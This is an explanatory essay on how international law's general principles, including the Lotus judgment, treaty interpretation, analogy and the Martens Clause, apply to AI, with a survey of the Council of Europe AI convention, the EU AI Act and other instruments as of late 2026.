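# How general legal principles apply to AI before specific rules exist

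## The sources of international law and the missing rules on AI

International law governs relations between states, on matters as varied as fishing rights, prisoners of war and damage from falling satellites. Most of it predates modern artificial intelligence (AI), and very few of its binding rules mention AI. When an AI system helps to choose a target in a war, or breaks into computers in another country, lawyers therefore look to older principles that are worded broadly enough to cover it.

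Three such principles are especially relevant to AI. The Martens Clause, a provision in treaties on the law of war, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and public conscience where no specific rule covers them. Due diligence is the standard of care for judging whether a state has tried hard enough to stop activities under its control from harming other states. Precaution is the principle that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in acting against a serious threat. These principles differ in legal force because they come from different sources of law.

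### Treaties, custom and general principles

No world parliament makes law for states, so international lawyers usually look for the law by starting from Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that hears disputes between states. The article lists treaties, custom and general principles of law as sources, and it lets judges use earlier decisions and scholarly writing as aids.

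A treaty is a written agreement that generally binds only the states that have consented to it. Signing is usually not enough, because most large treaties also require ratification, a formal confirmation that often needs a vote in the national parliament. They take effect only after a fixed number of states have ratified them. Until then, a signatory has only a limited duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

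Custom, or customary international law, is unwritten. To prove a custom, a lawyer has to show that states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they accept it as law, not out of habit or courtesy. A custom binds even states that have not signed a treaty on the subject, except those that objected persistently while it was forming. A custom specific to AI would be hard to prove today because state practice is only a few years old. Older customs are more likely to apply. For example, the duty to prevent harm to other states developed around rivers and factory smoke, and in principle it also covers AI, though states dispute how far it applies to computer networks.

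General principles of law are the third source. Classic examples, drawn from national legal systems, are good faith and the duty to repair damage one has wrongfully caused. A lawyer who relies on such a principle has to show that legal systems across the world share it, and national AI laws still differ too much for that. Robert Dickens, a lawyer at White & Case, said in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* that the new laws have "very substantial inconsistencies", although he saw some core principles starting to emerge.

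The name of this third source is confusing because lawyers also use "general principles" for rules that belong to the other two, treaties and custom. The Martens Clause appears in treaties. The duty to prevent harm, whose standard is due diligence, is custom. Precaution appears in many environmental treaties, but lawyers disagree about whether it binds states outside those treaties. So anyone who argues that a general principle covers AI has to say which source makes it binding.

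Soft law consists of norms, guidelines and declarations that states or companies adopt without binding themselves legally. A document titled "declaration" can still be a treaty if the states that adopted it meant to create legal duties. A state that ignores soft law commits no breach, but soft law can have legal effects later, for instance as evidence of what states accept as custom or of what a careful government would have done.

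### Precise rules and open-textured principles

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a precise rule. Drivers know in advance how fast they may drive, the police can measure compliance, and a judge has little to decide. But the rule fits some situations badly, since 50 is too fast on an icy road and may be needlessly slow on an empty one at dawn.

"Drive with reasonable care" is an open-textured principle, a legal standard worded so generally that applying it to a new case requires judgment. It covers driving on ice and in fog, and it would cover kinds of vehicle that did not exist when the legislature adopted it. But this generality also creates uncertainty, because a driver may learn what reasonable care required only from a judge after the accident, and another judge might have ruled differently.

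Technical change makes this trade-off sharper. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a rule much like a speed limit. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Anyone with the figures can check whether a model passes that threshold. But as training methods improve, developers get more capability out of the same amount of computation, and the threshold becomes a less reliable measure of risk. The Act therefore lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change it. A principle such as "take reasonable care in training powerful models" would not need updating, but until courts or regulators had decided some cases, no one could say with confidence what it required. The United Kingdom relies more on principles of this kind.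 Dickens described its approach to the International Bar Association as "vertical principles-based guidance", with the regulators for areas such as data, communications and competition each looking at their own sector.

### Duties of conduct, duties of result, and who owes them

Legal duties also differ in what counts as a breach. A state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to bring about a particular outcome, even if its intentions were good. Under an obligation of conduct, a bad result alone is not a breach, and the state is at fault only if it fails to make a proper effort. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient competently has done her duty even if the patient dies.

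Obligations of result and obligations of conduct both appear in the AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature in Vilnius. Article 24 requires each party to report on its implementation within two years of joining. This is an obligation of result, so failing to report is a breach. Article 5 contains an obligation of conduct, requiring measures that "seek to ensure" that AI does not undermine democratic institutions. If AI-made forgeries disrupted an election, that alone would not put a party in breach. A complaining state would have to show that the party's measures were inadequate. Obligations of conduct are more realistic for AI, since no government can guarantee that every system on its territory will work as it should, but they leave much room for argument about how much effort is enough.

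In both cases, states owe the duty. Companies cannot join ordinary treaties, and only states can be parties to cases before the ICJ. International law places some duties directly on individuals, chiefly the prohibitions of war crimes and similar offences, but it affects developers (companies that build and train AI models) mostly indirectly. States promise one another to regulate, and each then passes national law that binds the companies within its jurisdiction. If a state never passes that law, the state may be in breach, but the company has usually broken no international rule. This is a serious limitation for AI, because private companies build the most capable models.

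### The state of AI-specific rules in December 2026

The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI, but it is not yet in force. Article 30 requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) showed no change in November. Because the convention requires a waiting period of at least three months after the fifth ratification, it could not enter into force before April 2027 even if four more signatories ratified at once. The signatories include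 the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China.

The convention also requires less than the phrase "AI treaty" suggests. It aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but its full set of duties applies only to public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, Article 3 requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and each party declares for itself how it will do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the main principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticised this lack of clarity as a threat to legal certainty, made more serious by the private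 sector's large role in developing AI.

The convention has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still governs those activities. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, under Article 29 they must negotiate or choose some other peaceful means, but the article gives neither a right to go to court.

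The EU AI Act is in force and binds companies directly, but it creates no duties for states outside the EU. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes how the Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency for others and leaves the rest unregulated. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the remaining rules began to apply in August 2026.

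The large exception is the high-risk rules. An amending regulation of 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by area of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. A drawback of precise rules is that someone has to work out the details first, which can take years for a technology that moves this fast. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concluded that the EU had mainly gained time.

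The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that neither the Act nor the Council of Europe's convention directly confronts the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. That seems right for the convention but is a little harsh on the Act, because the code of practice accompanying its chapter on general-purpose models lists loss of human control among the risks that developers should assess. However, the code is voluntary, and following it does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

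Because the United States is home to most of the leading developers, a federal statute could cover more of the most capable AI models than any treaty now under discussion. Congress has not passed one, and such a statute would bind companies under American jurisdiction but give other states no rights. In October 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order that aimed to establish industry standards for AI development. Druzin and colleagues recount that the order concentrated on issues such as fraud, disinformation and cybersecurity, and that the Trump administration revoked it. For now the federal government has a softer measure, an agreement that a number of technology executives signed when President Trump brought them together in September 2026. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the agreement as focused mainly on self-regulation.

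The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is also soft law. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by reaffirming a "shared interest and common responsibility" in safe AI, which expresses a shared aim rather than a legal duty. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classifies it as a diplomatic statement. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks means of enforcement. The call also sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Its one advantage over a treaty is that developers could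 sign it themselves, so the promises come from the people who control the models.

Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported his suggestion that states could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build these systems must also be held accountable. A Secretary-General can urge states to act but cannot bind them. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the Security Council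 speech he asked for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, but only for a framework on AI risks in general. That framework could turn out to be soft law. The UN's existing forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026, and GDN Online noted that it was not intended to produce a treaty.

### Whether AI needs a treaty of its own

Not everyone regards the lack of a general AI treaty as a failure. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a University of California, Davis law journal, expresses doubt that treaties could or should regulate something as potentially widespread as AI. People worry about its effect on everything from school homework to nuclear war, which are separate problems. The essay proposes first identifying the problems that states need to solve together, then building a narrow regime for each.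 Its main example is armed conflict, where it describes AI as ready for international regulation. Narrower subjects also give governments less to bargain over, which should make agreement easier.

This argument is persuasive for harms that a single government can deal with at home, such as cheating in schools, where a treaty would add little. It is less persuasive for general-purpose models, because the same model can write essays and break into foreign networks, and rules for one use may not cover the other. Narrow treaties also take time to negotiate.

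Druzin and colleagues give a different reason for not waiting. They argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states now to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. If they are right, a basic legal framework exists even without a treaty. But this is a scholarly argument about what the law is, and they acknowledge that the exact legal contours of precaution remain debated. Every attempt to apply an old principle to AI faces the same doubt, so until states agree on specific rules, it is uncertain what binds them and, through them, the companies that build AI.

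## How courts decide when no specific rule applies

A court that finds no rule on a question has several established ways to decide it. It can treat whatever the law does not prohibit as permitted. It can read an old text to cover new facts, or reason by analogy from an activity the law already regulates. It can also turn to the general principles of law in Article 38(1)(c) of the ICJ's Statute. These methods can produce different results in the same case, so the outcome of a dispute about AI may depend on which one the judges use.

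### Permission by default: the Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas. The Turkish ship sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try him. The two governments agreed to put the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor.

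In the 1927 Lotus case, France disputed Turkey's right to prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. A treaty binding both countries said only that "principles of international law" should settle questions of jurisdiction, so the court had to decide which side needed to produce a rule. France argued that Turkey needed a rule allowing the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court accepted Turkey's view. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, as expressed in treaties or generally accepted usage, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". It found no rule against the prosecution and ruled for Turkey by the president's casting vote, after the judges split six to six.

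The resulting idea, which lawyers call the Lotus principle, is that states may do what international law does not prohibit. Applied to AI, it favours the states that host developers. A state may let a company train a dangerous model if no rule forbids the state to allow it.

Many lawyers now read the judgment more narrowly, for several reasons found in its text. The two governments had asked which principle, if any, Turkey had violated, so the judges were bound to look for prohibitions, though they added that the nature of international law also dictated this approach. They expressly confined part of their reasoning to the situation before them, a collision between ships under different flags. They also had another ground for the result, because the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory, and the courts of many countries already tried offences whose effects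 occurred at home. Finally, the judges presumed the opposite for acts abroad, stating that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it.

In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, the Dutch judge started from the same independence of states but reached the opposite conclusion, that a state's criminal law cannot apply outside its territory. Sovereignty alone therefore does not settle which presumption is right, since Turkey's freedom to prosecute reduced France's control over its own ships. States later reversed the result for collisions through the 1958 Convention on the High Seas and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which let only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state prosecute. When the ICJ gave its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, Judge Bruno Simma criticised his colleagues for still treating the absence of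 a prohibition as permission.

### Reading old words in the light of new facts

A court may find, by interpreting an existing rule, that it already covers a new case. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, for purposes of "comercio", or commerce. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that this included carrying tourists. The judges presumed that when states put a generic term into a treaty meant to last indefinitely, they expect its meaning to change over time.

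The International Court of Justice took the same approach to weapons in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Most principles of humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects people in war, are older than nuclear weapons, and the conferences that updated the rules in 1949 and from 1974 to 1977 did not deal with those weapons. The judges held that the principles apply to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". They thought it significant that nobody in the proceedings had argued otherwise. Judge Gilbert Guillaume had doubts about applying the traditional rules to nuclear weapons but deferred to this consensus among states.

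On this reasoning, an army that lets software choose its targets is still bound by the ban on attacking civilians. But a text can be interpreted this way only if its wording is broad enough to cover the new case. The word "commerce" can include new kinds of business, while a treaty on nuclear reactors does not cover data centres, however dangerous the AI models they run may be.

### Analogy

A judge who reasons by analogy accepts that an existing rule does not cover the case, but applies it anyway because the case resembles those the rule does cover in the ways that matter. The International Court of Justice did this in 1984, in a dispute between Nicaragua and the United States. One question was how quickly a state could withdraw a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction if the declaration set no notice period. The judges applied the law of treaties, which requires reasonable notice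 for withdrawal from a treaty of unlimited duration, and added that three days would not be enough.

It is harder to say how close the two situations must be. In the Lotus case, the Permanent Court of International Justice considered only precedents "offering a close analogy" to the ship collision. In 1996, some states argued that old treaty bans on poison and poisonous gases should cover nuclear weapons, since radiation also poisons people. The International Court of Justice did not accept this argument, noting that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, as with biological and chemical weapons, and that negotiations on nuclear weapons had not produced a similar general ban.

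If states have usually dealt with dangerous technologies one treaty at a time, a court may infer that they meant to keep doing so and decline to extend a treaty on another technology to AI. The legal analysis also depends heavily on what AI is compared to. A lawyer who compares a powerful model to a nuclear plant will look for licensing and inspection, while one who compares it to a published book will look for freedom of expression.

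### General principles from national and international law

When treaties and custom don't settle a case, judges can also use the general principles of law. The most systematic description of these principles is *General principles of law* (2025) by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law. It sets out twelve draft conclusions on how to identify the principles and what they do.

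To rely on a principle derived from national law, a lawyer first has to show that legal systems share it, by comparing laws and court decisions from the different regions of the world. The lawyer then has to show that the principle is compatible with the international legal system, and some principles fail this second test. For example, the right to have a court hear one's claim is common in national law, but it does not fit a system in which a state can be sued only if it has consented.

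The ICJ's 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment illustrates this, although the judges did not cite Article 38(1)(c). Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that had gone bankrupt in Spain. International law had no rules of its own on shareholders' rights, so the judges relied on a principle that national legal systems generally accept, which is that a company's rights are separate from those of its owners. They concluded that Belgium could not claim for harm done to the company.

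The Commission also accepts principles formed within the international legal system itself, if the community of nations has recognised them as "intrinsic" to that system. Weinem (2026) explains in *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?* that to meet this test, a principle must appear in various sources of international law and both reflect and regulate the system's basic features.

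The most disputed question in the project has been whether such principles belong under Article 38(1)(c). Bjorge argues in *General Principles of Law Formed Within the International Legal System* that they always have, drawing on the work of the committee of jurists that drafted the article in 1920. Lord Phillimore, the British member, meant principles that all nations accept in their domestic law. Baron Descamps, the Belgian president, wanted a broader reference to the legal conscience of nations. Albert de Lapradelle of France suggested leaving the origin of the principles unstated, and the final text did so. Dionisio Anzilotti, the committee's secretary-general and later a judge, wrote in the 1920s that principles of the international order should even prevail over those from national law.

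Three of Bjorge's opponents were members of the Commission during its debates. Sean Murphy of the United States accepted that international law could produce general principles of its own but wanted the category kept narrow. Mathias Forteau of France saw no real practice supporting it, and Michael Wood of the United Kingdom wrote that the traditional view covered only principles from domestic law. Governments have objected too. Brazil, in comments the United Nations published, wrote that general principles derive from national legal systems. The UAE Mission to the UN argued that the "intrinsic" test makes these principles hard to distinguish from custom, which at least has two clear elements.

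Bjorge's history makes a persuasive case that the drafters did not exclude principles formed within international law. It is less useful in answering the United Arab Emirates' objection, because it does not explain how a judge would recognise such a principle. If a lawyer who cannot prove a custom can present the same rule as a general principle, the requirement of state practice becomes much weaker. The Commission has tried to limit this risk through its choice of test. An earlier proposal, which Völkerrechtsblog compares with a later draft, would have accepted a principle simply because treaties and other international instruments widely recognised it. That test would have made it easier to accept precaution as a general principle, since precaution appears in many environmental treaties but is hard to describe as a basic feature of the international legal system.

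Draft conclusion 10 describes general principles as "mainly resorted to" when other rules do not "address or resolve" an issue in whole or in part. Oyarzábal (2025), who chaired the committee that prepared the text, explained in *General principles of law* that the committee chose both verbs deliberately. "Address" covers the case where no rule exists, and "resolve" covers the case where a rule exists but gives an incomplete answer. AI will often raise the second problem, since rules on war or computer crime apply to it but leave much open. General principles do not rank below treaties and custom, and a principle can exist alongside a treaty or customary rule with the same content.

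The International Law Commission has now finished this work. Its *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that members adopted all twelve conclusions on second reading on 27 April 2026 and completed the commentaries on 27 July. Weinem reports that the Commission then submitted the conclusions to the General Assembly. The conclusions do not bind states, and their influence will depend on whether governments and courts use them.

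### Can a gap remain? The Nuclear Weapons opinion

Lawyers often explain general principles, the third source of international law, as a safeguard against non liquet (Latin for "it is not clear"), a court's finding that the law gives no answer to the question put to it. A request that led to the ICJ's 1996 opinion tested this safeguard. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The judges found unanimously that no treaty or custom specifically authorised the threat or use of these weapons and, by eleven votes to three, that none comprehensively prohibited it.

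On a strict reading of Lotus, the judges could have called the weapons lawful without going further. Instead they applied the general rules on self-defence, the principles of humanitarian law and the Martens Clause. They concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, because such weapons can scarcely spare civilians. But they could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges cited every state's right to survive and the policy of deterrence that a considerable number of states had followed for years.

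The vote on this part was seven to seven, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. The seven judges who voted against it disagreed among themselves. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive prohibition existed, while Vice-President Stephen Schwebel thought the threat or use of nuclear weapons could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances.

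Schwebel wrote that after months of studying the law, "the Court discovers that there is none", and that it would have done better to give no opinion at all. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin defended the result, arguing that a court giving advice must state the law as it finds it and may not repair its defects, so no one should blame the judges when the law is inconclusive.

The judges also disagreed about what the lack of a rule meant. Guillaume concluded that states remain free to act where the law gives no guidance, so they may use nuclear weapons when their survival is at stake. Bedjaoui, who had voted for the same paragraph, insisted that no one should read it as suggesting that their use could be lawful. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer thought the ICJ could have closed the gap by reconciling the competing principles. He would have allowed a state to use nuclear weapons as a last resort, under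 very narrow conditions, if its existence was under threat.

Vereshchetin's defence is sound for advisory opinions, but it is harder to apply to a lawsuit between two states, where the judges have to rule for one side. A claimant that cannot prove the other state owed it a duty loses, so the practical result resembles the Lotus presumption. The 1996 finding also may not have been purely a non liquet, because the judges attributed their uncertainty to a lack of facts as well as to the state of the law. An opinion on AI could face both problems, because there are few specific rules to apply and experts disagree about what a model can do.

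### The objection from state consent

If states are bound only by rules they have accepted, judges who fill gaps seem to be making law without authority. Murphy warned the Commission that a loose approach to general principles could erode the requirement of state consent and perhaps unravel the system. This concern has some merit, since *General principles of law and the interpretation of CIL* describes general principles as emerging from a process of assertion and confirmation in which courts play a particularly prominent role. Stone Sweet and Andenas, in *The Law and Politics of the General Principles of Law*, see a dilemma for judges. Developing principles makes international law more effective, but it also exposes a gap between what states consented to and what they can control, and courts may then lose the support they depend on.

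Defenders of gap-filling can reply that states consented to it in general terms when they accepted the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which lists general principles as a source of law. The Court can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. When some states argued that answering the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons would turn the judges into lawmakers, the Court replied in 1996 that its task was to identify, interpret and apply existing principles and rules. States can also change a result they dislike, as they did with the Lotus rule on collisions, although this takes time and enough of them have to agree.

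A court that refuses to fill a gap also favors one side, because its refusal usually lets the acting state continue and leaves the injured state without a remedy. With AI, the benefits of a gap would go mainly to the few countries where the leading developers work, while the risks could reach countries that have no say in how those companies operate. This argument for filling gaps is fairly strong when judges interpret a treaty or rely on a principle that national legal systems plainly share. It is weaker when they declare a principle "intrinsic" to international law, because governments then have less evidence for checking the claim.

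### A state that hosts the training of a hazardous model

Suppose a company in State A is training a general-purpose model that can find and exploit flaws in power grid software. State B uses such software and wants A to impose safeguards. No treaty mentions such models, and both states agree to let the ICJ decide.

State A would first cite Lotus to argue that B must identify a rule against hosting the company. B can also draw on the judgment if someone in A uses the model to shut down B's grid, arguing that it may prosecute the attacker under its own law because the effects occur in B. But B cannot send its police into A to make an arrest, and a prosecution after the blackout does not oblige A to regulate the company beforehand.

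B would therefore look for an existing text that covers the model. If both states have joined the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, B could cite Article 6, which requires parties to criminalise producing or distributing a computer program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain hacking offences, if the maker intends that use. A model could count as a computer program, even though the drafters were thinking of simpler tools. It would be harder to show that the model was "designed or adapted primarily" for those offences. The company would answer that it is building a general assistant that is also good at hacking, and it would probably win on this text.

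B could compare training the model to building a chemical plant near the border. Under international law, a state is already expected to assess an industrial project before approving it if the project may cause significant damage in a neighbouring country. In both cases the danger arises on A's territory, where A can inspect and license the operator. A would reply that, unlike a plant, which can leak by itself, a model on a secure server harms nobody until someone uses or steals it. That difference is real, but it shrinks as models become able to act with less human direction.

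To establish a general principle, B could survey national laws and show that legal systems in every region hold people responsible for harm they cause by carelessly running a dangerous activity. These systems differ on whether an operator should also pay when it was not at fault, so the principle they share is probably no wider than a duty of reasonable care. B would then have to show that this duty suits relations between states. Its best evidence is that customary international law already contains a similar duty to prevent harm, which the ICJ applied to greenhouse gas emissions in its 2025 opinion on climate change.

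B is therefore unlikely to win a ruling that the training itself is unlawful. It has a better chance of showing that A must take reasonable care to prevent the model from causing serious harm abroad. The parties would then have to argue about what reasonable care requires of a government whose companies train such models.

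## The Martens Clause and weapons that use AI

The Martens Clause, the law of war's provision for cases without a specific rule, first appeared in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. States have since repeated it, with small changes, in many of the main treaties on armed conflict. Its best-known application to AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person intervening. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. Lawyers still dispute the clause's legal effect, which determines whether it restricts them.

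In 1899 the signatories declared that in cases their regulations did not cover, "populations and belligerents" would remain protected by the principles of international law. They traced these principles to "the usages established between civilized nations", "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". Lawyers now most often cite the version in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under that article, where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles derived from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

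### A compromise over resistance in occupied territory

The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian professor of international law who chaired the committee on land warfare at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The committee was trying to agree on who may lawfully fight. Its draft protected regular soldiers, organised militias and the inhabitants of unoccupied territory who spontaneously took up arms against an approaching invader. It did not protect people who rose up after the invader had taken control, and an occupying army could treat them as criminals and shoot them.

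Germany and other large military powers were content with that, but Belgium and other small states, which were more likely to be occupied than to occupy others, objected. The Belgian delegate, Auguste Beernaert, did not want his country to endorse an occupier's powers in advance. Britain's delegate, General John Ardagh, proposed an article preserving the right of an invaded people to resist by every legitimate means, and the German delegate opposed it.

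On 20 June Martens tried to break the deadlock by reading out a declaration that the conference could not foresee every case, but did not intend to leave unforeseen cases to the arbitrary judgment of military commanders. Beernaert accepted this, Ardagh dropped his proposal, and the committee adopted the disputed articles. The declaration went into the convention's preamble. It did not settle whether an occupier could execute a captured resistance fighter. States settled that only in 1949, when the Third Geneva Convention gave prisoner-of-war status to organised resistance movements that meet certain conditions.

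In *The Martens Clause: Half a Loaf or Simply Pie in the Sky?* (2000), the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese argued that Martens designed the declaration to resolve a diplomatic deadlock, and that the delegates never seriously discussed whether humanity or public conscience could create law. His argument is convincing about 1899 but less conclusive about the clause today, because states have since repeated it in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and moved it from the preamble to the main text in Protocol I.

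### Reminder, guide or source of prohibitions

On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that custom still binds states where no treaty applies. This rules out the argument, which lawyers take from the Lotus judgment, that whatever treaties do not prohibit is allowed. But under this reading, a weapon is unlawful only if a treaty or customary rule prohibits it independently of the clause. The United Kingdom took this position before the ICJ in the nuclear weapons case. It accepted that the lack of a specific treaty ban did not make the weapons lawful, but insisted that their opponents had to point to a customary rule against them.

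On a more generous reading, the clause is a guide to interpretation. When an existing rule is vague, the lawyer applying it should prefer the meaning that better protects people. The clause can then make existing prohibitions stricter, but it doesn't create new ones.

On the broadest reading, the clause can itself make a weapon unlawful for offending humanity or public conscience, even if no other rule prohibits it. *Principles of Humanity* (Staiano, 2025) attributes this view to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. The ICRC wrote that a weapon not covered by existing rules would breach the clause if it was "determined per se to contravene" humanity or public conscience.

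Both sides can find support in the clause's wording. If the clause were only a reminder about custom, its references to humanity and public conscience would add nothing. This problem is greatest in Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on civil wars, whose version leaves out custom. But the 1899 text and Additional Protocol I, also from 1977, protect people through "principles of international law" derived from humanity and conscience, so a lawyer who relies on humanity or conscience still has to show that a legal principle has formed.

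### The clause in court

The most quoted endorsement of the Martens Clause comes from the trial of the German industrialist Alfried Krupp and his managers. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg called the preamble containing the clause "much more than a pious declaration" and described the clause as a "legal yardstick" for cases that the detailed rules do not cover. On the charge of plundering factories in occupied countries, however, the judges could rely on detailed Hague rules protecting property, so, as Cassese pointed out, they didn't need the clause to convict. The case is therefore weaker support than the quotations suggest for treating the clause as an independent source of prohibitions.

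The ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons also praised the clause but applied it cautiously. The judges called it "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", which is the passage that writers on AI like best. They also rejected any doubt about its continuing existence, although Russia had argued that it became redundant once states had adopted a fuller code. But they used it only to confirm that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons. They took the prohibitions themselves from other rules, chiefly those that protect civilians and forbid unnecessary suffering.

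Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented, went further and thought the clause gave the principles of humanity and public conscience continuing legal force of their own, with content that could change with conditions. The majority did not adopt this view. Staiano, who favours the interpretive reading, says the ICJ used humanitarian principles to construct a prohibition on nuclear weapons. That is too strong, because the judges left open whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence.

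Cassese had a chance to apply his ideas as presiding judge in the Kupreškić case, which a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in January 2000. The defendants were Bosnian Croats accused over a 1993 attack on the village of Ahmići that killed more than a hundred Muslim civilians. The chamber said state practice shows that humanity and public conscience are not independent sources of international law. But it added that when a humanitarian rule is "not sufficiently rigorous or precise", judges must define its scope by reference to those two principles.

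The chamber gave the example of an army that carries out many attacks, each in a grey area between lawful and unlawful harm to civilians. The judges thought the clause could justify finding the whole series unlawful because of its cumulative effect. An AI system that recommends thousands of targets with a small error rate could produce this pattern, since its errors could add up to civilian harm that is hard to defend even if each strike is defensible.

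The chamber was bolder on reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state commits to force an enemy to obey the law. It found that customary law forbids reprisals against civilians, even though there was little state practice to support such a ban. It reasoned that the clause lets judges give more weight to what states accept as law and less to what they do. Cassese defended the same idea in his article. The British defence ministry's 2004 manual on the law of war called the chamber's reasoning unconvincing, and a 2005 ICRC study of customary law said it was difficult to conclude that such a ban had yet formed. The verdict did not depend on either passage, because other rules already forbade the massacre of villagers.

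An International Criminal Court decision in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, gives the interpretive reading more practical support. Staiano recounts that the judges used the clause to identify reducing the suffering of war as a basic aim of humanitarian law. They concluded that the war crimes of rape and sexual slavery also cover victims who belong to the same armed force as the perpetrator. The objection that judges should not widen a criminal offence after the event has less force when the question is which weapons a state may buy.

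No international court has declared a weapon unlawful based on the Martens Clause alone. The decisions best fit the view that the clause guides the interpretation of existing law. Those who treat it as an independent source of law can quote supportive sentences from Krupp and the ICJ, but cannot point to a result that depended on it.

### The argument over autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against "killer robots", made the fullest case against fully autonomous weapons under the clause in *Heed the Call* (2018), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It argued that the clause applies because existing treaties contain general rules on weapons but nothing specific on fully autonomous ones. It then argued that the principles of humanity require people to treat others humanely and to respect their life and dignity, and that machines,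 unlike soldiers, cannot feel compassion, weigh an unforeseen situation or understand what it means to end a life. It cited opinion polls and opposition from governments, scientists, religious leaders and Nobel Peace Prize winners as evidence of the public conscience. It concluded that these weapons would fail both tests and that states should ban them by treaty.

The strength of the argument from human dignity is that it does not depend on how well the machines perform. Under the ordinary rules, using an autonomous drone that cannot tell a tank from a bus is unlawful in a city but may be lawful in an empty desert, and better software could make it lawful in the city too. If killing by machine offends human dignity in itself, better software would not remove the objection.

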